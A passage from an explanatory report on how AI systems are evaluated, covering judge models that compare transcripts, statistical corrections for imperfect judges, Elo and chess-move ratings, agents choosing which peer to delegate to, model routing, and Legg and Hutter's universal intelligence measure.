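Suppose k is 1.5, which means the judge picks the stronger of two models about 82% of the time when their abilities differ by one unit. The target wins 60 of 80 comparisons with a reference model whose ability is 1.0. The researchers add one to the wins and one to the losses, so that winning or losing every comparison doesn't produce an infinite estimate. The log-odds are ln(61/21), or about 1.07. Dividing by 1.5 gives a gap of 0.71, so the target's estimated ability is 1.71.

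The final figure is a weighted average of these estimates over all reference models and benchmarks. Benchmarks get more weight when the judge's preferences on them track ability more closely, and a small adjustment moves the average towards the reference models' mean. The judge sees every pair in both orders because judge models can favour a transcript based on its position.

In one physics question from the study, the models had to find the possible energies of a simple quantum system. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model with an ability of 0.01, recalled the standard result and answered in 722 characters. GLM-5.2, with an ability of 1.71, derived the result in 2,141 characters. The judge, an open-weight model called Kimi K2 Thinking, preferred GLM-5.2's answer regardless of which answer it saw first, and gave the derivation as its reason. When it rated each transcript on its own, it gave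 both a 6.

The comparison showed a difference that the single ratings did not. But GLM-5.2's derivation wrongly gives 1 as the sum of two squares that add up to 2, and the judge missed this error every time it read the transcript. The judge rewarded GLM-5.2 for including a derivation, whether or not it was sound.

### How accurate the judges were

The table gives the mean squared error of each method over the 16 targets.

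| Method | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Surface features | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Single ratings | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Pairs | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

An error of 0.26 means the estimates were typically off by about half a unit of ability, compared with almost 1.2 units for the baseline. That is accurate enough to tell a strong new model from a weak one, but not to rank models of similar ability. In coding, for example, the abilities of the early-2026 targets ranged only from about 0.9 to 1.9.

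The researchers also scored each method by how much probability it gave to the target's true ability, a measure that penalises confident mistakes. On this measure, pairs beat the baseline overall and in coding and cybersecurity, but the improvement in science and mathematics was not statistically significant.

Coding and cybersecurity tasks require a system to act, see what happens and decide what to do next, so their transcripts contain many decisions for a judge to compare. A transcript from a science question may contain little more than a short argument. The study can't separate the effect of the kind of task from that of the subject, but the results of a further experiment fit this explanation. Judges' verdicts on coding and cybersecurity transcripts predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as verdicts on transcripts from those subjects did. But verdicts on mathematics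 transcripts predicted coding ability with an error of 2.52, 18 times the error from coding transcripts and no better than the baseline.

To find out which parts of a transcript matter, the researchers removed them one at a time:

| Removed | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Tool use | – | – | 0.17 | 0.79 |

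The errors in the top row differ from those in the earlier table because this experiment used at most 40 items per domain. The increase in mathematics could be due to chance. Tool use made up about half of the transcripts in both coding and cybersecurity, yet removing it made the estimates worse only in cybersecurity. Removing the model's ordinary messages made no significant difference in any domain.

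Removing a third of every transcript usually had little effect on accuracy. The main exception was cybersecurity, where removing the last third raised the error by 0.43. An evaluator whose judge can't read long documents can therefore often give it only part of each transcript. Estimates become much less accurate, however, if the provider hides the reasoning.

Makers of closed models usually hide their models' reasoning. The researchers tested six such models on coding tasks: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With reasoning hidden for all models, including the reference models, pairs beat the baseline on all six and on all eight open-weight models from early 2026. The baseline is a low bar for leading models because it tends to underrate new systems.

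More impressively, the error for pairs did not grow in any of the four domains as targets moved further ahead of the strongest reference model, while the error for the other methods did. New models are usually stronger than their predecessors, so a method without this property would fail when evaluators most need it.

Comparing pairs is also the most expensive method, because the judge compares every target with every reference model on every item. It cost between $55 and $105 per half-year period, compared with $2 to $7 for single ratings and a few cents for embeddings. Using only a tenth of the items cost about $6 and still beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity.

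### When the judges failed

The worst failure came in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared in the data. In mathematics, the mean squared error was 0.24 for the three targets that weren't reasoning models and 6.20 for the five that were. The judges placed those five 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. An evaluator who relied on these estimates would have missed one of the largest jumps in capability of recent years.

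The judges and the reference models all dated from late 2024, and none was a reasoning model. Unfamiliar text explains only part of the failure, because when the researchers hid the reasoning from the judges, the error for reasoning models fell to 3.37 but was still far above the error for the others. Surface features did even worse in that period, with an error of 578 in mathematics, probably because the researchers had fitted the formula to models with short transcripts and it produced absurd values for very long ones.

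Comparing pairs also failed in some quieter periods. The method did not beat the baseline in four of the ten target periods, five in mathematics and five in science. It was about level with the baseline in mathematics in early 2024 and in science in late 2024, and worse in mathematics in early 2025 and early 2026. In early 2026, judging more items increased the error. If a judge consistently prefers the wrong feature, more verdicts repeat the mistake and make the estimate look more certain.

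The reference models also go out of date. For science targets from early 2026, the error was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025 and 10.39 with those from 2023. Judges did about as badly on targets that were older than the reference models by the same margin, so rising capability doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Judges seem to need examples from roughly the same generation as the system they are judging.

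The main results also come from a lenient version of the problem, in which an item counted as easy if the three strongest reference models solved it, even if weaker models failed. The researchers repeated the analysis using only items that every reference and target model had solved, which matches the case of the two systems with perfect scores. The table gives the error of pairs as a fraction of the baseline's error, so a value of 1 means no improvement.

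| Condition | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three strongest reference models solved the item | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Every model solved the item | 1.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Part of the change arises because the measure of true ability also changes, since items that move out of the easy set become part of that test. Even so, an observer would probably learn little from reading fifty perfect answers to science questions. Transcripts of fifty completed programming jobs would be much more useful.

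### Whether a weaker judge can grade a stronger system

The judges in this study came from the reference models, so they were often weaker than the systems they assessed. In cybersecurity in early 2026, the judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, had an ability of 1.01, while all eight targets were stronger, at 1.11 to 2.12. Ability estimates based on its verdicts still had an error of 0.20, compared with 1.70 for the baseline. In coding, the same judge was weaker than six of the eight targets, and the error was 0.11.

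Kimi K2 Thinking was also the judge in mathematics in that period. Its ability there was 1.64, higher than most of the targets', but its verdicts did worse than the baseline. The content of the transcripts seems to have mattered more than whether the judge was stronger than the targets.

The researchers also tried each of the three strongest reference models as the judge. Changing the judge typically changed a task's error by 0.30, much less than the typical gap of 1.09 between pairs and the baseline. For their main results, they used whichever of the three made the most accurate predictions about the reference models, which was not always the strongest. In mathematics in early 2025, for example, they used Llama-3.3-70B rather than the stronger DeepSeek-V3.

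All three candidate judges were among the best models of their time, so we can't tell from these results how small and cheap a judge an evaluator could use. Combining the three judges' predictions rarely helped much, although it reduced the error in mathematics in early 2025 from 3.97 to 2.75. The choice of reference models had a clearer effect. Removing the strongest did far more harm than removing the weakest, probably because a strong new model has to be compared with one near its own level.

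A judge that can recognise good work but not produce it has to rely on signs of quality, some of which are misleading. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues described three biases of judge models in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). A judge model can favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because the model wrote it. Presenting each pair of answers in both orders deals with the position bias. In the transcript study, leaving out cases where a judge assessed its own work made no difference to the results.

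Length is harder to deal with because it is sometimes a real sign of ability. GLM-5.2, the better model, wrote a derivation that was longer than its rival's answer. The surface features included length but predicted much less well than pairs, so the judges must have used other information too. Still, a developer could presumably raise a weak model's rating by training it to write out derivations for everything.

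### Correcting a judge with a few true labels

Judge models more often have the simpler job of marking answers right or wrong, and evaluators commonly report the share of answers the judge passes as if it were the system's accuracy. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains why that share is usually wrong. It depends on the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects).

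share passed = accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a system is right 70% of the time, and a judge passes 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, the judge passes 63 of the 70 right ones and 12 of the 30 wrong ones, so the system appears to be right 75% of the time. Judging more answers won't bring this estimate closer to 70%.

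People can mark a small sample by hand to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Solving the equation for accuracy then gives a correction called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

accuracy = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected accuracy is (0.75 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1), or 70%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes both at the same rate. An error of one percentage point in the share passed becomes an error of two points in the corrected accuracy when J is 0.5, and ten points when J is 0.1.

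An alternative called PPI++ starts from the hand-marked answers and uses the judge only to adjust the result:

accuracy = share right in the marked sample + λ × (share passed elsewhere − share passed in the marked sample)

Suppose people mark a sample of answers and find 68% right, while the judge passes 74% of that sample and 78% of the unmarked answers. The unmarked answers seem slightly better than the sample, so with λ (lambda) at 0.5 the estimate rises to 70%. The evaluator chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, the best λ is close to zero, which leaves the hand-marked figure almost unchanged, so PPI++ works better with a bad judge than the Rogan-Gladen estimator does.

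The drawback of PPI++ is that it needs marked answers from each system under evaluation. With the Rogan-Gladen estimator, evaluators can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for every system, but only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with all of them.

Suppose system A is right 80% of the time and system B 75%. The judge passes 85% of A's correct answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones, but for B the figures are 90% and 55%, perhaps because B writes more persuasively. The judge therefore passes 76% of A's answers and about 79% of B's, so the weaker system scores almost three points higher. If the evaluator corrects both scores using the judge's error rates on A, A comes out at 80% and B at 86%, which more than doubles B's false lead.

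Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and not sharing the correction if the values clearly differ. This check would miss the problem in the example, because J is 0.45 for both systems. Fiedler also notes that a shared correction requires similar values of J, but that similar values don't prove it is safe.

In a test with real data, the judges' accuracy varied widely with the subject and the model being marked. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked two smaller models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. In mathematics, Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.64 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's biology answers, with an interval that included zero, so it may not have been able to tell right answers from wrong ones at all.

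Using the same correction for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which was better. Uncorrected verdicts could also be misleading, even in mathematics, the easier subject. The true difference in accuracy there was only 0.3 percentage points, but Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts showed a difference of 4.6 points in the other direction.

The transcript study made a similar assumption. It measured how the judge's preferences related to ability among the reference models, then applied the same relationship to the targets. This relationship held closely enough for most targets in coding and cybersecurity, but not for the first reasoning models. The estimates for those models were systematically wrong, in the same way as when one correction is applied to two dissimilar systems.

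### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt studied how much marking an AI judge saves when people must still mark some answers to correct it. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024), they proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

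A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a system gets 90 of every 100 answers right, and 90% of the judge's verdicts are correct. The judge is most useful if it makes all ten of its mistakes on right answers. It then passes 80 answers, all of them right, and rejects 20, of which ten are right and ten wrong, so even in this case a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

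Estimating the system's accuracy with a standard error of two percentage points takes 225 hand-marked answers without a judge, and still takes 125 with unlimited verdicts from this judge. If the judge is equally likely to be mistaken about right and wrong answers, about 137 are needed. The largest possible reduction in hand-marking approaches one half only as the system's accuracy approaches 100%.

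This calculation assumes that people mark a random sample. An evaluator who already knew that the judge never passed a wrong answer could save much more by marking only the answers it rejected, but finding that out also takes labels.

The limit matters most for the newest systems, which are often better than any available judge. It applies to marking individual answers, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a weaker model can place stronger ones on an ability scale. In that case, the known abilities of the reference models replaced the true labels, and an estimate that was off by half a unit was still useful. A weak judge is much less useful to someone who needs to know whether a system is right 90% or 92% of the time.

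### When checking is easier than solving

The limit depends on how accurately the judge marks answers, and a judge can be better at marking than at answering. For example, most people need some time to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but checking that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes a few seconds. A judge can mark that answer with complete confidence even if it could never have found the factors itself.

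The advantage is greatest when something other than the judge checks the answers. Tests can check a program, and a proof checker such as Lean can mechanically verify each step of a formal proof. Suppose a system solves 90% of its programming tasks and the judge could solve only half of them, but by running the tests the judge gives the correct verdict 98% of the time. The evaluator in the earlier example would then need about 43 hand-marked answers, instead of 137, to get the same precision.

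Many questions offer no such shortcut. A judge without access to sources has to know the date of an obscure treaty to mark an answer about it. The experiments of Xiao and colleagues suggested that, on this kind of question, the judge's advantage over the system it marks comes from its knowledge. A weaker judge knows less, so it has less of this advantage.

A good mechanical check still covers only what somebody thought to include. Software can pass every test and still be insecure or impossible to maintain. The transcript study avoided these problems because the researchers had an answer key and removed every wrong answer before the judges saw the transcripts. An evaluator without a key would have to find another way to remove wrong answers first, or risk the judge rewarding a wrong answer because it is well written.

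Some work has no answer key even in principle, so judges can rely only on their own judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, included tasks of this kind in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented evidence on skills that matter for AI research. In one task, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*.

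Training methods may contribute to this gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. As Newsroom America notes, the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. If training does contribute to the gap, models' judgement will improve most slowly in the fields where evaluators have no other way to check an answer.

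### AI systems that write the tests

A judge model can mark only the tests it is given, and people have to write harder ones as systems improve. Lu, Hu and Clune tried to automate the writing of tests in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025). One language model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", which can be a copy of the same model. For each task, the scientist writes instructions and a way of scoring the answers. It uses a record of earlier tasks and results to propose new ones.

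This search tests a much wider range of abilities than a fixed benchmark. The researchers applied it to models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families and found thousands of capabilities and failures, some of them surprising. People who reviewed the automatic scores mostly agreed with them.

The result is better at showing which tasks the subject can do than at measuring how capable it is. The scientist chooses the tasks, so the share that the subject passes depends on that choice as well as on the subject's ability. An evaluator could measure ability by giving the same tasks to several reference models and fitting an ability scale. If two systems both got perfect scores, an observer could also ask the scientist for harder tasks until one of them failed.

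To find the limits of the strongest systems, the test writer has to produce questions that are too hard for them and still have the correct answers. Sometimes it can start from the answer, for example by multiplying two large prime numbers and asking for the factors, or by planting a fault in a working program and asking the subject to find it. But this doesn't work for most abilities that evaluators care about, and for those a test writer weaker than the subject is likely to produce tests that are too easy, or hard tests with wrong answer keys.

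Designing a good evaluation also involves deciding what is worth measuring. METR tested this skill by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that models are improving rapidly, with METR rating newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than what METR's staff would use.

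METR had no quick way to check these designs, so its researchers had to read and score them. Matt Putz, who contributed to METR's update, expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

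## How agents judge each other in games and shared work

A game needs no answer key, because its rules decide who won. Two AI systems can therefore learn about each other by playing, and anyone who records the results can rate them. The usual method is the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess. It gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers:

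expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the ratings, and a draw counts as half a win. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%, a 200-point lead gives about 76% and a 400-point lead about 91%. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant. If K is 20, a player with a 200-point lead gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat.

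This is the same curve as in item response theory, with an opponent in place of the item. One unit of ability on the earlier scale equals about 174 Elo points. Calculating the ratings requires only the results, so someone who can't play chess can still rate grandmasters, whereas judge models need some competence in the work they assess.

### Rating language models by their results

Game Arena, a platform for AI competitions, rates language models this way. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) report ratings for 39 models from 147,015 matches in ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and word association. They fit the ratings to all the results at once instead of updating them after each match, since a fixed version of a model doesn't improve with practice. Every game has equal weight in the overall rating. Models also swap sides, because moving first can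 be a large advantage. In Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, the first player won 62% of the time.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 356. Carbon should score about 59% against Argon. The difference between Argon and Fable 5.2 is too small to show which is stronger.

These ratings can differ a lot from benchmark results. Epoch's index gave both Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in October. In the games, Fable 5.1 is rated only 232, low enough that Argon should score about 68% against it. An overall game rating can also hide differences between games. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were rated almost the same in the first release, at 247 and 243, but Sol beat Opus 5 at poker by 118 to 82, while Opus 5 beat Sol in most of the board games.

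Like well-matched test items, matches between close rivals are the most informative. Plomecka and colleagues' scheduler therefore arranges fewer matches between two models once there is more than 95% confidence about which is better, which reduced the number of matches by 62%. When the researchers replayed a complete chess tournament with the same rule, they needed only 1,462 of the 6,120 games to produce a ranking that had a correlation of 0.997 with the ranking from all the games.

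Elo ratings from different sources are not comparable. Game Arena rates OpenAI's o3 at 165 relative to the other models in its pool, while *LLM CHESS* (2025) rates it at about 758 relative to a chess engine of known strength that the models played. A rating based on games against an engine is also imprecise if there are few games. For example, if a model wins 9 of 30 games against an engine rated 800 and loses the rest, its estimated rating is 653, but the 95% interval extends about 135 points in each direction.

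*When Elo Lies* (2026) examined ratings based on Codeforces, a programming contest site. It found that the same model could get drastically different ratings depending on the order of its submissions, the choice of contests and chance differences between runs.

### Rating players by their moves

Results accumulate slowly. A chess professional may play only 50 games a year (Regan, 2012, *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*), but those games contain well over a thousand decisions. A judge that can evaluate each decision has much more evidence than one that relies on results, and doesn't need to correct for the strength or luck of the opponents.

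Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used the chess engine Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position. Their model then describes how likely a player of a given skill is to choose each move. It first gives every move a weight:

y = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

Here δ is how much worse the move is than the best one, measured in pawns and scaled down when one side is far ahead. A player with a low s, or "sensitivity", notices small differences between moves, and a player with a high c, or "consistency", more reliably avoids clearly bad ones. The model converts the weights into probabilities by solving p = p_best^(1/y) for all moves together, so that the probabilities add up to one.

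Suppose a level position has only two possible moves, one a full pawn worse than the other. With the values that Regan and Haworth fitted, a player rated 2700 Elo would choose the worse move about 10% of the time, and a player rated 1600 about 21% of the time. Hundreds of choices would therefore be strong evidence of which player made them, though a single choice would be weak evidence.

The fitted values changed smoothly with Elo rating. Players at 2700 chose the engine's top-ranked move 56% of the time, compared with 43% for players at 1600. Regan and Haworth also found that players with the same rating in the 1970s, the 1990s and the 2000s played about equally well, although many chess players had believed that ratings were inflated. Game results alone could not test this belief, because they only show how players performed against opponents of their own time.

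In principle, this method needs a judge much stronger than the players, but Regan and Haworth's engine was only about level with the best players in the data. They limited how far it looked ahead to keep the computing time manageable, which put its strength at roughly 2650 to 2700.

A judge weaker than the players it assesses may still be good enough to rank them. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* describes Guid and Bratko's analysis of fourteen world champions with Crafty, an engine rated no higher than about 2620. Readers objected that many of the champions were stronger than Crafty. Guid and Bratko repeated the analysis with the stronger Rybka 3 and got a very similar ranking. José Raúl Capablanca still came first and Wilhelm Steinitz last, although Garry Kasparov moved ahead of Anatoly Karpov and Bobby Fischer did much better. An earlier statistical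 study by Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) concluded that a stronger engine was unlikely to reverse the order of two players whose scores differed significantly.

Scores varied considerably between engines, so a player's average error is meaningful only when compared with other players' errors under the same engine. Judge models' verdicts needed reference models for comparison for the same reason.

Move quality can also predict results. According to CNRS News' *How should chess players be rated*, Alliot developed a method that estimates how likely each player is to make a mistake in a given situation and uses this to simulate matches. Its predictions were more accurate than those based on Elo ratings.

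Average move quality depends on the positions a player gets into, which weakens it as a measure of ability. Guid and Bratko warn that Capablanca's excellent score partly reflects a preference for simple positions. An average also doesn't show when the good moves occur. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) show that a cheat could use an engine only in the hardest positions and leave the overall rate of engine-like moves unchanged. FIDE, the world chess federation, relies on such a rate in its standard detection method. In simulated games, Turk and Polson caught these cheats by testing whether a player's accuracy rose as positions got harder.

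*Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM* (2024) describes a neural network that learned to estimate players' ratings from example games, without an engine to evaluate the moves. In one very fast game between players rated 2922 and 3163, the network estimated both at about 1460. The average rating in its data was around 1500, and few of the games were by players that strong. The judge models that underrated the first reasoning models made a similar mistake.

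### Choosing which peer to trust

Few jobs have a tool that can score each step, as a chess engine can score each move. An agent that delegates work to other agents often sees only whether each task succeeded, and it has to choose among them while still learning how good they are.

Suppose peer A has completed 3 of 4 tasks correctly and peer B 14 of 20. A has the higher success rate, 75% against 70%, but four tasks are not much evidence. If the agent starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, its estimate is (successes + 1) / (tasks + 2). That gives 67% for A and 68% for B. A's true rate could easily be anywhere from 28% to 95%, while B's probably lies between 48% and 85%. The chance that A is the better peer is almost exactly 50%.

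If only one task remains, B is very slightly the better choice. If many tasks remain, trying A again is probably better. If A's true success rate is 90% and B's is 70%, an agent that always uses B loses about 20 successes in every 100 tasks. If A's true rate is only 50%, ten more trials of A would lose about two successes, and the agent can then go back to B.

A standard rule for this problem, called the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus for uncertainty to each peer's record:

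score = success rate + √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of tasks delegated so far and n is the number given to that peer. A's score is 0.75 + 0.89 = 1.64 and B's is 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10, so the agent tries A. A's bonus shrinks as it gets more tasks. A would have to fail four times in a row before the agent switched to B.

Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, tested whether language models choose sensibly between peers when delegating work. A model had to delegate 50 simple arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two simulated peers. In the main setting, peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%. Before each choice, the prompt showed how many questions each peer had received and how many it had got right. The prompt also included a reminder that a peer with few attempts might deserve another try. The researchers ran the test 30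 times each with Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

All three models tended to settle on one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it. In many runs a model gave nearly all 50 questions to A, and in many others nearly all to B. The models also did this when both peers were equally good. Qwen often kept choosing A even when A was right only 10% of the time. GPT-5 explored more than the others, but still much less than the UCB rule.

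Some wrong choices were unavoidable in the main setting, because even if each peer had received 25 questions, the better peer would have had the better record only about 70% of the time. The models' mistake was to stop collecting evidence so early.

A further experiment tested whether Qwen knew what to do separately from whether it could do it. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 40%. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen mostly chose the worse peer in the last ten rounds in 50% of runs, no better than picking a favourite at random. When the prompt included the UCB formula, the figure fell to 23%. When a calculator worked out the scores and Qwen only had to choose, it fell to zero. Developers can apparently fix much of the problem by leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software.

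### What models expect before they have evidence

A language model may start with much stronger expectations about a peer than a uniform prior, which assumes very little. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) measured some of these expectations with a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player's guess shows how far ahead it expects the others to think. If the others guess at random, their average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and one more step of reasoning gives 15. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the same of everyone else, all players guess 0.

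Kim gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model played 50 times against "humans", 50 times against "other AI models" and 50 times against "AI models like you". The table gives the median guesses of five of them.

| Model | Humans | Other AIs | AIs like you |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 14.4 | 11 |
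| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Of the 28 models, 21 guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. Twelve of these had a median guess of 0 against both kinds of AI. For 20 of the 21, the mean guess was lower still when the opponents were described as "like you", though usually only slightly. Kim interprets this as self-awareness, and as a sign that these models consider themselves the most rational players. A simpler explanation is that the models associate the words "AI models like you" with perfect reasoning. Kim acknowledges that the results may depend on the wording of the prompts.

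The experiment measured what the models expected of their opponents, not whether those expectations were accurate, because the opponents did not exist. If all 28 models in Kim's data had played a single game using their median guesses against other AIs, the average guess would have been about 7.8 and the target about 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with a guess of 5. GPT-5 and the other models that guessed 0 would have lost because they overestimated how far the other models would reason.

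The models' guesses against humans were more realistic. Kim notes that people most often guess between about 22 and 33, and if their average is 30, the best guess is 20. But the experiment is famous, so the models may simply have learned its results from their training data.

Similar expectations could distort delegation, although the game doesn't test this. Suppose an agent starts out trusting other AIs as if it had seen them succeed at 18 of 20 tasks. After seeing Peer A succeed at 3 of 4 tasks, the agent would estimate A's success rate at 88% instead of 67%, and A would have to fail many times before the agent lowered that estimate much.

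### Sending each question to the best model

A router is a program that sends each question to the model predicted to answer it best, or to the cheapest one that is good enough. Routing can help when models have different strengths. Suppose half of a company's questions are about programming and half about mathematics. Model A answers 90% of the programming questions and 70% of the mathematics questions correctly, while model B answers 75% and 85%. Either model alone would answer 80% of all the questions correctly. A perfect router would raise this to 87.5%, and one that misclassified a fifth of the questions would raise it to 84.5%.

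A correctness model can act as a router if it predicts success from the question alone. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes a simpler method based on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. The method sorts the prompts into 30 types by meaning and calculates each model's win rate on each type. The router then sends a new question to the model with the highest win rate for that type. If voters often declared a tie on that type, the router treats the question as risky and can ask the user to clarify it or have a second model check the answer.

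Gu found that knowing the type of prompt improved predictions of which model would win. But these predictions also used the content of the two answers, which a router doesn't have when it chooses a model. Gu also did not test whether routing produces better answers. A model's simple win rate depends partly on which opponents it faced. Fitting a separate Elo-type rating for each type of prompt would correct for this, but it would need enough votes on prompts of each type.

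Choi and colleagues did measure the gains from a related method. Four models of very different strength (GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) each answered a question, chose a peer to consult and revised their answer, three times in all. Their selection rule, MACE, predicts each peer's usefulness from its past results and from how much its answer differs from the others, then adds an uncertainty bonus, as UCB does. MACE learned on half of the questions. The table shows the models' average final accuracy on the other half, with the rule fixed.

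| How the models chose a peer | Graduate-level science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 57.6% | 68.3% |
| Their own judgement | 46.0% | 60.3% |
| At random | 43.9% | 57.6% |
| Always the same neighbour | 45.2% | 54.2% |

The models' own judgement was only slightly better than choosing at random. On one set of science questions, GPT-5 consulted Qwen in 294 of 297 cases, which Choi and colleagues present as a failure to explore. Qwen was the best of the other three models on those questions, so GPT-5 may have made the right choice, though it had hardly any evidence about the alternatives.

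The gains depend on how much the models differ. When the researchers used four stronger and more evenly matched models, MACE's lead over the models' own judgement on the science questions fell from about 12 percentage points to about 4. MACE also learned from an answer key, which showed after every round whether the revised answer was right. In ordinary work, a router would have to get this feedback from users, tests or a judge model, and would learn their mistakes too.

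Price can matter as much as accuracy. In Game Arena, Gemini 4 Carbon costs about 28 cents per turn, adjusted for differences between games, and GPT-6.1 Sol costs 2.4 cents. Carbon should score about 70% against Sol, so a router could reserve Carbon for questions where that advantage is worth nearly twelve times the price.

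## Comparing systems that are built differently

An evaluator can rank language models with one set of written questions, because all of them can read and answer. More varied systems may have no test in common. A chess program can't answer questions about contract law, a language model without a camera or motors can't steer a robot through a warehouse, and an ape can't read written instructions. Item response theory doesn't solve this, because it can place two groups of test-takers on one scale only if something links their results, such as questions that both groups answered. When systems that are built differently can attempt the same tasks, their scores may still be a poor guide to which is more capable, even if the same scoring ranks similar language models correctly.

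### How task weights decide a ranking

Suppose system A scores 90 on arithmetic and 40 on navigation, and system B scores 50 and 80. If arithmetic has a weight of 0.7 and navigation 0.3, A gets 75 overall and B gets 59. If the evaluator reverses the weights, A gets 55 and B gets 71. With equal weights, they tie at 65.

A task's scoring rule can act as a hidden weight. If a stricter rule halves both systems' navigation scores, A leads by 55 to 45 under equal weights, although neither has changed.

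The weight given to each test matters less when comparing similar language models, because the stronger one usually does better at most things. If one model scores 90 and 80 on two tests and another scores 70 and 60, the first ranks higher whatever the weights. Systems built for different purposes can rarely be ranked so clearly. Perrier argues more generally that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose.

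### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) try to avoid choosing tasks by including every task a computer could set. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent (a program, an animal or a person) chooses actions, and the environment responds to each one with an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. The reward takes the place of instructions, so the agent doesn't need to understand language.

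An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ. The terms are:

- π (pi) is the agent, described only by how it chooses its next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. Its inner workings don't matter.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game of chess or a series of bets on coin tosses. The measure includes every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided the total reward never exceeds 1.
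- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no short description.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

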